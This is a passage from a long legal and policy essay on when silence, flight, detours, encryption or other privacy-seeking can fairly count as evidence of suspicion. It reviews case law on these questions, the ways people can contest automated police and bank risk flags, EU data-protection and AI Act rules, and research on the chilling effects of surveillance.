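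The Court went further in *Salinas v. Texas* (2013). Salinas went voluntarily to a Houston police station and answered questions about a double murder until an officer asked whether his shotgun would match the shells from the scene. He fell silent, looked at the floor and bit his lip. Prosecutors used this reaction as evidence of guilt, and the Court upheld his conviction, though no majority agreed on the reason. Three justices said he should have told the officer that he was relying on the Fifth Amendment. Two others would have rejected his claim even if he had, and four dissented.

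Justice Alito, who wrote for the three, conceded that a suspect might stay silent out of embarrassment or to protect someone else, as well as to think of a good lie. He defended requiring suspects to say they are claiming the protection because this lets officials dispute the claim or offer immunity, and leaves a record of the suspect's reason. Someone who avoids a camera or switches off a phone has no official to tell. If courts applied the same requirement to gaps in data, people would lose the protection without having had a chance to claim it.

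Jurors in England and Wales may count a defendant's silence against them, under detailed rules. The *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act* (1994) applies when defendants rely in court on a fact that they could reasonably have been expected to mention to the police but did not. Jurors may then draw "such inferences from the failure as appear proper". One aim is to discourage the "ambush defence", in which a suspect says nothing to the police and first gives an explanation at trial.

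*Adverse Inferences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on the Act, explains the limits on inferring guilt from silence. A court may not convict on silence alone. The police must have asked a question, so a court cannot draw the inference against a suspect who refuses to leave his cell for an interview. In one case, the Court of Appeal held that the jury had no basis for an inference because officers had mistakenly asked a rape suspect about the wrong date. Illness, confusion or shock may excuse silence. Police conduct may also excuse it, because a solicitor who has been told little or nothing about the case can have a good reason to advise a client not to answer. By that standard, an agency that will not say what it suspects gives people a good reason not to explain themselves.

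In *John Murray v. United Kingdom* (1996, reproduced on the legal website lagen.nu), the European Court of Human Rights examined a similar law from Northern Ireland. Police had found Murray on the stairs of a house where the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had been holding a man captive. The captive testified that the IRA had forced him to record a confession, and that he had later seen Murray in the house pulling the tape out of a cassette. Murray never explained his presence, and the trial judge drew strong inferences from that.

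The European Court held that a conviction must not rest "solely or mainly" on silence, but that judges may consider silence in situations which "clearly call for an explanation". It noted several safeguards in Murray's case: the police had warned him about the consequences of silence, the prosecution first had to present a case strong enough to convict him, and the judge had to give reasons that a higher court could review. The Court still found a violation of his right to a fair trial, because the police had kept him from a lawyer for the first 48 hours. The British Parliament responded by amending the 1994 Act. Since 2003, the amendment has barred the inference if the police question suspects in custody without giving them a chance to consult a solicitor.

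The requirement that the prosecution present its case first has a mathematical justification. Suppose guilty people stay silent twice as often as innocent people. If the other evidence makes a defendant 80 percent likely to be guilty, silence raises the probability to 89 percent. A system that searches a whole population starts from a much lower probability. If one person in 10,000 is a threat, silence raises the probability that a randomly chosen person is a threat from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent.

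### Refusal and flight

Two Florida officers boarded a bus during a stop in Fort Lauderdale and, without any particular suspicion, asked Terrance Bostick if they could search his luggage. They found cocaine. In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), the US Supreme Court said that the test for such encounters is whether a reasonable passenger would have felt free to say no. It also repeated that "a refusal to cooperate, without more," does not justify detaining anyone. If it did, people would not really be free to refuse, because officers could detain them for refusing.

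The words "without more" limit the rule's protection, because an officer can often cite another factor alongside the refusal. The deputy who stopped Alek Schott mentioned nervousness and a lack of detail about his trip. A scoring system could also satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. If it flags people at 40 points and adds 10 for refusing a search, refusal alone flags nobody, but refusing is enough to flag anyone who already has 30 to 39 points.

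American courts treat running away as more suspicious than refusing to cooperate. In *Illinois v. Wardlow*, where a man had run from the police in Chicago, five justices held that being in a high-crime area would not have justified a stop by itself, but that the location and his unprovoked flight together did. They called headlong flight "the consummate act of evasion" and the opposite of going about one's business. They said they had to rely on common sense because courts had no empirical studies of suspicious behavior. An agency with years of records on stops and searches has a much weaker excuse for not checking its assumptions against them.

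The other four justices agreed that flight is sometimes suspicious, but they did not think the officer's brief testimony justified this stop. Justice Stevens listed innocent reasons for running, such as catching a bus, getting out of a storm or avoiding "a bore or a bully". State courts had been divided on how to treat flight. Joh contrasts a Nebraska ruling, which accepted fear of brutality and unjust arrest as legitimate motives for avoiding the police, with a Wisconsin one that called flight "undeniably suspicious". Since *Wardlow*, lower courts have disagreed about whether avoiding a checkpoint is suspicious enough to justify a stop, an inference that Border Patrol's plate readers make easy to draw.

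Boston police looking for burglars had only a vague description of three Black men in hooded or dark clothing. Jimmy Warren, who is Black, ran when officers approached him, and they later found a gun nearby. In *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the description was too general to justify a stop and that his flight did not make up for it. The court cited the Boston police's own data, which showed that officers disproportionately stopped and questioned Black men, often the same men repeatedly. It reasoned that such a man might run to avoid "the recurring indignity of being racially profiled" as easily as to hide a crime.

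The court threw out Warren's conviction but still let judges consider flight. It told them to take the police data into account when deciding how much weight to give it. In effect, the court recognized that flight is weaker evidence when the person has more reason to avoid the police.

### Travel profiles

The Supreme Court first approved something close to a travel score in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). Andrew Sokolow paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills. He flew from Honolulu to Miami, a round trip of about 20 hours, and stayed only 48 hours. He used a name that did not match the listing for his phone number, seemed nervous and checked no luggage. Drug agents stopped him in Honolulu and found more than a kilogram of cocaine. The Court accepted that each fact was consistent with innocent travel, but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. The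 facts could still count as evidence if they fitted the agents' "drug courier profile", as long as an agent could explain them to a judge.

Justice Marshall objected in dissent that such profiles can adapt to whatever an officer sees. He listed earlier cases in which agents had thought it suspicious to leave a plane first, last or in the middle, and to hold a one-way ticket or a round-trip one. A written set of weights could prevent this, since nobody could change it after seeing the passenger. This is an advantage of scoring over hunches, but a court can check it only if the agency discloses the weights.

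*United States v. Arvizu* (2002) is even closer to the plate reader program, because it began with an automated alert. In January 1998 a sensor detected a vehicle on an unpaved Arizona road that smugglers used to get around a Border Patrol checkpoint. An agent drove out and found a minivan carrying a family. The driver stiffened and did not look at the agent. The children's knees were raised, as though their feet were resting on cargo, and they waved in an odd, mechanical way. The van then took the last turn that would avoid the checkpoint. The agent stopped it and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

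The appeals court had set aside most of these facts because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a "divide-and-conquer analysis" and said that judges must consider the facts together. Weak signs can add up, but the sensor alert, the unpaved road and the final turn all came from one decision to go around the checkpoint, so they weren't independent. The driver's manner and the children's raised knees were separate evidence, which the agent gathered by going to look after the sensor alert.

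### Missing evidence

US federal courts have a precise rule on when missing electronic evidence can count against someone in a civil case. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the lost information can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. But the judge may tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

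Some courts had previously allowed the inference when a company was merely careless. The committee that drafted the new rule explained that information lost through negligence may have favored either side, including the one that lost it. The same reasoning applies to any unintentional gap in a person's data, such as the missing travel history of someone who has never traveled.

Courts have applied the rule to disappearing messages. In *FTC v. Noland*, a case about an alleged pyramid scheme, the defendants began using Signal with automatic deletion the day after their leader learned that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating. They deleted the app shortly before handing over their phones. In 2021, a federal judge in Arizona allowed an adverse inference. Google, which the game company Epic sued over its app store, had let employees decide whether to save chats that were otherwise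 deleted after 24 hours. In 2023, the judge in that case told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic.

Both cases involved features that many people use every day. The inference was fair because the parties had a legal duty to keep the messages and knew that a government agency or an opponent wanted them. In *Noland*, the timing also suggested why the defendants had changed apps. A protester who turns on disappearing messages before anyone has started a case has not broken such a duty.

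### What makes the inference fair

These rules differ, but five conditions recur in them. The table compares how far two court settings and two of the screening systems described earlier meet those conditions.

| Condition | Deleted messages in a US lawsuit | Silence in an English police interview | Private accounts in a US visa application | A detour recorded by Border Patrol's cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
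| A prior duty to provide or keep the information | Yes | No, but the police must have asked | Yes, for the visas covered | No |
| Notice that withholding may count | The lawsuit or investigation itself | Yes, in the police caution | Yes, if the officer gives the warning | No |
| A chance to explain first | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, at the interview | Not before the stop |
| Other evidence | Proof of intent to deprive | A case to answer | Not necessarily | Yes on paper, often thin in practice |
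| A known decision-maker | Judge | Judge or jury | Visa officer | Rarely |

The detour fails nearly every test, while the visa rule meets several.

Each condition prevents a different mistake. A duty separates people who withheld something from people who never had it. Notice makes the withholding more informative, because a person who knows the consequences and still refuses probably has a reason, though it may be a principle. A chance to explain can bring out facts missing from the records, such as a father's stroke. The requirement for other evidence keeps anyone from deciding the matter on a weak sign alone. If people know who made the decision, they know whom to ask for a correction.

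An agency could meet some of these conditions fairly easily, such as by stopping avoidance from pushing anyone over the threshold or by writing to people before refusing them something. Publishing its criteria would have a bigger drawback, since smugglers would read them too. But an agency cannot satisfy the first condition by changing its software, because drivers have no general duty to pass a camera and only a legislature could create one.

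### Suspicion has always needed less than proof

Defenders of scoring can make a strong case that these conditions don't apply to a flag, because courts impose them before punishing someone or deciding a case, and a flag does neither. An officer does not have to warn people that running will look suspicious, or hear their explanation before following them. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the case that allowed brief stops on reasonable suspicion, an officer saw two men pacing in front of a store, looking in the window and conferring. This was lawful, but the Supreme Court held that he could stop them to find out what they were doing.

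Police may also base a stop on a database record. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy looked up a truck's plate, learned that the owner's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Court upheld the stop 8–1. Defenders of AI monitoring can argue that if a record and the common-sense assumption that the owner is driving are enough to justify a stop, a well-tested travel pattern should be too.

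The reply justifies looking more closely at someone, but the low standard has conditions. An officer must be able to give a judge specific reasons for suspecting that particular person, and must let the person go if nothing turns up. The record in *Glover* also pointed to a specific offense, because a person without a valid license was probably driving at that moment, whereas a detour doesn't point to any offense.

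The source of the suspicion also has to be reliable. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. The tip was accurate, but the Court unanimously held that it had not justified searching him, because the officers could not judge the caller's honesty or knowledge. A flag from a system with secret criteria and no published error rate gives a deputy little more to go on. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police may rely on another department's bulletin only if that department had reasonable suspicion when it issued the bulletin. A judge could therefore ask whether Border Patrol had reasonable suspicion, but the question seldom comes up because a traffic violation gives the deputy a separate legal ground for the stop.

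### Inferences written into law

Legislatures can avoid these limits by writing the inference into a statute. Since 2013, French courts in money-laundering cases have presumed that money came from crime if the way someone moved it can have no purpose except to hide its origin or owner. The defendant has to show otherwise. In June 2025, a law against drug trafficking extended the presumption to cryptocurrency transactions made with anonymizing tools. These include mixers, which pool many people's coins so that outsiders cannot trace them, and currencies with built-in anonymity.

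The extension matters because such tools have other purposes. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so anyone who receives a coin from you may be able to see what else you have paid for and how much you hold. Prosecutors would otherwise have to show that hiding dirty money was the only plausible reason for the transaction, but now they can rely largely on the choice of tool.

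The French rule still meets several conditions for a fair inference. People can read it before they act, and a judge hears their explanation. Defendants who bought their coins with wages may have bank records to prove it, but those who acquired them years ago for cash may have no proof. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) that states may use such presumptions within reasonable limits, if defendants have a real opportunity to rebut them.

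Since September 1, 2025, Russian law has required judges to treat the use of software or hardware for reaching blocked websites to commit a crime as an aggravating circumstance, which is a reason for heavier punishment. The law mainly targets virtual private networks (VPNs), privacy tools that route internet traffic through another server. Using a VPN is not itself a crime, and the rule does not count it as evidence of guilt, because prosecutors still have to prove the underlying offense.

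Russia punishes people for what they post, including statements about the war in Ukraine. It blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, and Russians ordinarily need a VPN to open either site. Almost anyone convicted over a post there could therefore face the heavier sentence for using a VPN, whether or not they had tried to hide who they were. This weakens the comparison a defender could make to a longer sentence for a robber who wears a mask.

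## Finding out about a flag and challenging it

A chance to explain is useful only to people who know they are under suspicion. Suppose a nurse drives home from night shifts on back roads because she dislikes the cameras on the highway. In two months, officers stop her three times for minor traffic violations, ask about drugs and let her go. She suspects a system has flagged her car. To end the stops, she has to confirm that the flag exists, learn the reason for it, show that the reason is wrong and get an agency to delete the flag. Contestability is the practical ability to do all of this.

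### Learning of the flag

When police disguise the reason for a stop, a flagged driver gets a warning about a lane change and no mention of the flag, so she would have to ask the agency whether it flagged her. The US Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct federal records about themselves, but it also lets law enforcement agencies exempt their record systems from those rights. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record of her.

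Some of this secrecy has a good reason. If a smuggling ring could ask about each of its ten cars, the answers would show which ones the police knew about. An agency can't solve this by answering only harmless people, because a refusal would then reveal that the agency suspected the person asking.

She could sue, but a federal court will hear the case only if she has standing, which requires a concrete injury caused by the agency. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged an Army program that collected information about civilians' lawful political activity, arguing that it discouraged people from speaking out. The Supreme Court rejected the suit by five votes to four because a "subjective chill" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one.

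*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made the requirement harder to meet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the NSA intercept foreigners' communications, because they often spoke to people the agency was likely to target. Some had paid to travel abroad rather than discuss sensitive matters by phone. Five justices held that future interception was not "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid it. Under that rule, the nurse could not count the cost of the extra fuel she uses on back roads as an injury.

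The majority was reasonably concerned that anyone could otherwise get into court by taking an expensive precaution. It also said its ruling would not shield the program from review, because the government had to notify people it prosecuted with the intercepted evidence. But prosecutors did not start giving defendants that notice until October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

The nurse has a better case than these plaintiffs because officers actually stopped her. But she would still have to link the stops to a flag, and Ahmad Zaidan's lawsuit over SKYNET failed because it lacked such a link.

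### When asking looks suspicious

Trying to find out may itself attract suspicion. If she checks her car for a tracker or tries a different route to see whether the stops continue, she gives the system more unusual behavior to record. If she argues with an officer, he may treat her worse. Joh cites 1971 research that found police were more likely to arrest suspects who disrespected them.

That research concerned face-to-face encounters, and there is no public evidence that any agency's software adds points for complaints or requests for records. Software could do so by accident if a complaint creates a new entry in a database that it reads. Los Angeles's LASER program, for example, gave people a point for each "quality police contact". An agency could prevent this with little effort by storing requests and complaints where the scoring software cannot read them.

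### What watchlist lawsuits achieved

People on US terrorist watchlists have gone further with such challenges than anyone flagged by a pattern-detection system. Most could prove an injury because airlines had refused to let them board.

Police handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to fly from San Francisco in January 2005. She sued in 2006. The government fought the case for years, partly by claiming that the evidence included state secrets. After a trial, a federal judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by checking the wrong boxes on a form. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

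Thirteen other people challenged the government's complaint procedure because travelers could not use it to find out whether they were on the no-fly list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated their right to due process. The government then told seven of them that they were not on the list. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents barred from flying can learn that they are on the list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. A federal appeals court found the new procedure adequate in 2019, although the government may still withhold some reasons and evidence.

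The larger watchlist, which mainly leads to extra searches and questioning, is closer to the nurse's situation. In 2019, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that the government had violated the due process rights of a group of Muslim Americans on that list. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that delays and searches at airports and borders did not deprive them of any liberty the Constitution protects. It also rejected their claim that the list damaged their reputations, partly because the government had kept their status secret, which also makes a flag harder to discover.

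Getting off a list may not settle the matter either. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents had offered to take him off the no-fly list if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 while his lawsuit was pending, then argued that he had nothing left to sue about. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same conduct.

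### When the facts are right

Ibrahim could prove that she did not belong on the list because the agent had made a mistake on a form. The nurse has a harder task, since she does avoid the cameras. If she obtained her record, she would find nothing to correct. She objects that driving on back roads is weak evidence of smuggling, and to prove it, she would need to know how often the agency's flags lead to contraband.

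A right to correct errors in her own data doesn't give her those figures, which are statistics about other people that the agency may never have compiled. She could offer her work schedule to explain the night driving, but that would give the agency more information about her without showing that its method is unreliable.

Trade secrets can block this kind of challenge too. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who saw a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, before sentencing him to six years in prison. The company would not disclose how it weighted the factors, so the defendant could dispute errors in his record but had little means of arguing that the company had given the record too much weight. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it and the defendant could check most of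 the data about himself, but it required warnings about the tool's limits in later cases.

### Suspicion that banks must keep secret

American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury Department and may not tell the customer. Banks and other businesses filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The law also protects them from lawsuits over the reports. Many other countries have similar bans on "tipping off", because a money launderer who learned of a report could move the money before police arrived.

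Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that AI makes these suspicions even harder to contest. Clerks used to judge individual transactions, but newer models keep recalculating a customer's risk from patterns across many accounts and countries. In their example, a customer makes a lawful payment in one country, while the bank's software in another country rates the customer as high-risk because of their contacts. Other branches may then delay payments or close accounts, leaving the customer with no single decision to challenge and no clear evidence to dispute.

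The argument is plausible, but Pavlidis and colleagues support it with legal analysis rather than data on how often this happens. The secrecy also predates AI, since customers could not see the clerk's report either. AI adds the risk that the bank cannot explain the suspicion, even to a regulator who is entitled to ask.

From July 2027, a new EU regulation will require meaningful human involvement when banks use automated systems to refuse or end a customer relationship. Customers will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, but these rights will not cover reports of suspicion. A customer could learn why the bank closed their account without learning that the bank had also reported them to the authorities.

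American law also makes it a crime to split up a bank deposit to avoid the report that banks file on cash transactions of more than $10,000, even if the money is honestly earned. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to seize bank accounts based on the deposit pattern. In 2013 it took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a Mexican restaurant in Iowa and deposited her takings in small amounts. It eventually returned the money. The Treasury's inspector general later examined a sample of such cases and found that the money was legal in roughly nine out of ten.

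### Why opacity defeats a remedy

European law gives flagged people more protection. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive that requires screening of air passengers' booking data, but interpreted it narrowly. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on* (2022), the digital rights network EDRi regretted the decision to uphold it.

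The court ruled out self-learning systems because the directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria, which such systems could change without human intervention or review. It added that they would undermine the directive's safeguards. If nobody can tell why the program produced a match, the official who checks it cannot properly review it, and passengers who use their right to go to court cannot show that the result was discriminatory.

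The ruling's wording may not cover a model that an agency trains once, reviews and then leaves unchanged, because such a model doesn't alter its own criteria. The argument about opacity would still apply if nobody could explain the model's matches.

The court also addressed the possibility that criminals would ask how the screening works. Authorities must help passengers understand it well enough to decide whether to sue, but need not reveal the criteria at that stage. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. A smuggler would therefore have to sue to learn the details. But passengers who face only a few extra questions at the airport may never realize there was a match to challenge.

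The CJEU also required the criteria to cover both incriminating and "exonerating" circumstances, and told officials to review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. A road-monitoring system that followed these rules would have to account for the nurse's night job as well as her route.

### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision based solely on automated processing, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits, if a lender relies heavily on the score. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not say how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied scores while banks made the decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, SCHUFA would have avoided the rules by leaving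 the last step to the bank, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

Border Patrol's arrangement with local police creates the same gap. The deputy making the stop doesn't know how the system chose the car, and the agency, which does know, can say it only passed on a tip. Mike (2026) goes further and argues that a flag can count as an automated decision when it changes a person's standing in a system and affects their later opportunities. On that view, the nurse could challenge the flag itself, whatever each officer decided afterwards.

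In an Austrian case, a phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave her some information about her score, but that information suggested her credit was very good. The company said trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

In a 2025 ruling, the CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she would not be able to understand it. The court suggested telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU's summary of the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law may not set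 a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. Loomis had no comparable way to have the secrecy claim in his case tested.

A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, covers police work. It lets member states restrict people's access to their records to protect an investigation. People can then ask the national data protection authority to check the records for them. The authority may tell the nurse only that it has checked, so neither she nor a smuggler who made the same request would learn whether they had been flagged. It could still order the police to correct an error. This partly solves the problem of the ring with ten cars, if the authority has enough staff and understands the software.

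### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Wiggin, a law firm, cites an official example of a system that uses only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. EU law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated analysis of someone's movements, so the ban might cover a score based only on a driver's detours.

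Because of the word "solely," a police system that also uses facts linked to a crime may fall outside the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasizes that other forms of crime prediction remain legal. Some of these tools count as high-risk systems, which must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

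In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality |
| August 2, 2026 | Rules for enforcing the bans |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk requirements, including those for police and migration systems |
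| August 2, 2030 | High-risk requirements for older systems that public authorities use |
| December 31, 2030 | Requirements for AI in the EU's large border and police databases |

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The article does not specifically exempt police, but it allows exceptions under EU or national law, and police secrecy rules will probably create them.

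It is unclear how useful the right is before December 2027. It seems to have applied since August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

AlgoSoc warns that operators could avoid the duty to explain by deciding that their own systems are not high-risk. This loophole is serious for some tools but smaller for risk scores, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The requirement of a significant effect is a more likely obstacle for the nurse, because a police force could argue that a ten-minute stop doesn't qualify.

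### Checks that change one feature

An agency, or an inspector with access to its software, could test how much avoidance matters by replacing the sign of avoidance in each flagged person's record with an ordinary value, leaving the rest unchanged, and recalculating the score. If the score falls below the threshold, the person would not have been flagged without that sign.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 drivers in a month, and officers find that 20 of them are smugglers. The tests could sort the flags like this:

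| Why the system flagged the driver | Drivers | Smugglers | Share who were smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance was enough by itself | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Avoidance raised the score over the threshold | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Other signs were enough | 600 | 16 | 2.7% |

The checks need little computer time and don't require the agency to publish its criteria. The main burden on investigators is that officers must record the result of every stop, including those that find nothing. When the scorer is a language model, the tester should run each version of the file several times because the answers can vary.

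The test can underestimate the effect of avoidance if other features act as proxies for it. Changing one feature alone can also create an unrealistic record, such as a phone that is always on but receives no calls at night. A careful tester would change related features together.

### Rules against counting avoidance

A rule that avoidance alone can never trigger a flag would spare the 100 drivers in the first row and miss one of the 20 smugglers. It would not help the 300 drivers whose other points fell just short of the threshold. Congress adopted a similar rule for bank deposits in 2019. The IRS may now seize money over a suspicious deposit pattern only if the money came from an illegal source or the pattern was meant to conceal another crime.

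Removing the feature would spare those drivers too, but officers would miss four smugglers out of 20. The net loss may be smaller, because officers would have 400 checks to use elsewhere. If one in 100 of the next drivers on the list is a smuggler, those checks would find four and make up the loss. If only one in 1,000 is, they would probably find none. Removing the feature therefore loses little when avoidance is no better a clue than the next one available.

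A complete ban on counting avoidance would deprive investigators of useful evidence when a tool is rare and used almost exclusively by criminals, such as an EncroChat phone. Offenders could also exploit any form of avoidance they knew the police ignored. The CJEU accepted a similar argument when it refused to exempt whole groups of passengers on flights to and from the EU, because criminals could exploit the gap. A legislature could instead bar agencies from counting avoidance unless they had measured how strong a sign it was and an independent inspector had checked the result. Investigators would then have to wait until they had enough cases to test a new sign before using it.

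### Publishing the criteria

Published criteria would let people see what counts against them and argue that it shouldn't. They would also help smugglers adapt, though to some criteria more than others, since smugglers can stop renting cars more easily than they can avoid driving to the border.

An agency could reduce the risk of helping smugglers by publishing only its error rates and the share of flags that depend on avoidance. Smugglers would learn almost nothing from these figures about which road to take, but the nurse would get the evidence she lacks. An inspector could see the full criteria in confidence. The explanation the CJEU suggested for the Austrian customer would be riskier here, because a smuggler who learned that driving past the checkpoint would have prevented the flag could use that to avoid the next one.

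### Joh's proposals

Joh proposes changes to legislation, court rulings and police training. Her example of legislation is a 2012 bill, which Congress did not pass, that would have presumed police need a warrant to use drones and limited what they collected. A warrant requirement for movement histories would end most searches for suspicious patterns, because police without a suspect have nobody to name in the application. They could still look up a particular car after a crime. This proposal would hinder investigators the most.

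She also wants courts to demand better reasons for suspicion and to require police to check their hunches in some cases. She criticizes *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), in which a federal appeals court let a password-protected file count toward suspicion. She thinks judges should recognize that avoiding surveillance may be as much a sign of wanting privacy as of guilt. This view is too generous to some extreme measures, as her own comparison with burglar's tools suggests. A better test would be to ask the government how common a precaution is among innocent people, which would mostly add to investigators' preparation time.

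Courts can apply such a test only to the cases that reach them. Defendants can ask a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful stop, but police rarely charge people when they find nothing. Most harmless people would need to bring a lawsuit to challenge a stop, as Alek Schott did. Even defendants seldom succeed. Joh cites a 1979 study in which judges excluded evidence in 1.3 percent of 2,804 federal cases, although many of those cases probably involved no such request.

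Training would cost the least. Joh suggests teaching officers to rule out innocent explanations and showing them how often particular profiles prove correct. The people who write a system's criteria need these lessons more than patrol officers do, because one bad criterion can cause thousands of stops. But this information may change little by itself. The deputy who stopped Schott seems to have known that most searches found nothing, yet he kept making them. Joh also recommends changing incentives, since departments often push officers to make many stops and arrests.

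## Effects on speech, association and protest

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, association or inquiry because they fear surveillance or punishment. Someone who hears that the police take an interest in encrypted chats may quietly leave a tenants' group that uses them to avoid being flagged. Unlike a driver whom the police have stopped, who can complain, this person has no flag to challenge, and no agency will have a record of the decision to leave.

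Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not say and meetings they did not attend. The law professor Frederick Schauer, who wrote the first comprehensive account of the subject, thought its assumptions about human behavior were "most likely unprovable". Researchers have since found indirect ways to test them.

### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

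Schauer (1978) argues in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* that people stay silent because they fear punishment. The law is uncertain and courts make mistakes, so even someone who plans to say something lawful runs a risk. Suppose a blogger thinks there is a 1 percent chance that prosecutors will mistake her post about a bombing for incitement, and that defending herself would cost $100,000. Her expected cost is $1,000, so she will drop the post if publishing is worth only $500 to her. A clearer law that cut the risk to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected cost to $100, and she would publish.

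The legal scholar Jonathon Penney doubts that people calculate like this, since they often do not know what the law says. In *Chilling Effects* (2025), he draws on social psychology to argue that people who feel watched and unsure of themselves do what they think others approve of. They may go silent, but more often they say something safer. The blogger might publish a post praising the police. *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) had earlier argued from psychological studies that people under surveillance conform to their group, even when they do not notice it.

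Penney names four things that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the power of whoever is watching. In an interview published as *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney said that people react more strongly when they have reason to think they or their group are targets than when they only know about mass surveillance. A risk score that counts privacy-seeking as a sign of threat combines all four, because it uses records of people's conduct, applies secret criteria, singles out individuals and can lead to a police stop. The theory therefore predicts a strong chilling effect among people who know about such a system.

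The four factors are broad enough to fit many results after the fact, so the theory needs tests that could prove it wrong. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, praised the book but thought it relied too heavily on American cases.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. If Schauer is right, clear rules and a low risk of punishment should end most of the chill. If Penney is right, people will still hold back under clear rules if someone powerful is watching them in particular.

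### Searches and page views after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, including some about PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but many more people now knew about it, so researchers could compare what people did online before and after the leaks.

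Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in the United States and ten of its trading partners throughout 2013. They chose 282 search terms, some from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, some that volunteers thought embarrassing, and some that were popular. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble. After the Snowden leaks, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell.

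Google publishes only an index from 0 to 100 for each term, so the figures do not show how many searches people gave up. The result also changed between drafts. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, described an earlier version in which the fall was small and appeared only in the United States. It called two tweets' claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

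Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked instead at Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. Penney counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 articles on topics that the Homeland Security list linked to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell by about 19 percent after the June 2013 leaks. Penney then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual change.

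The article on Hamas distorted the results, because its readership soared during two wars in Gaza. These are the figures without it, next to the groups of articles that Penney used for comparison:

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend after the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Changed from rising to falling |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Changed from rising to falling |
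| 23 on domestic security agencies | 19%, but within the range of chance | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, within the range of chance | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Kept rising |

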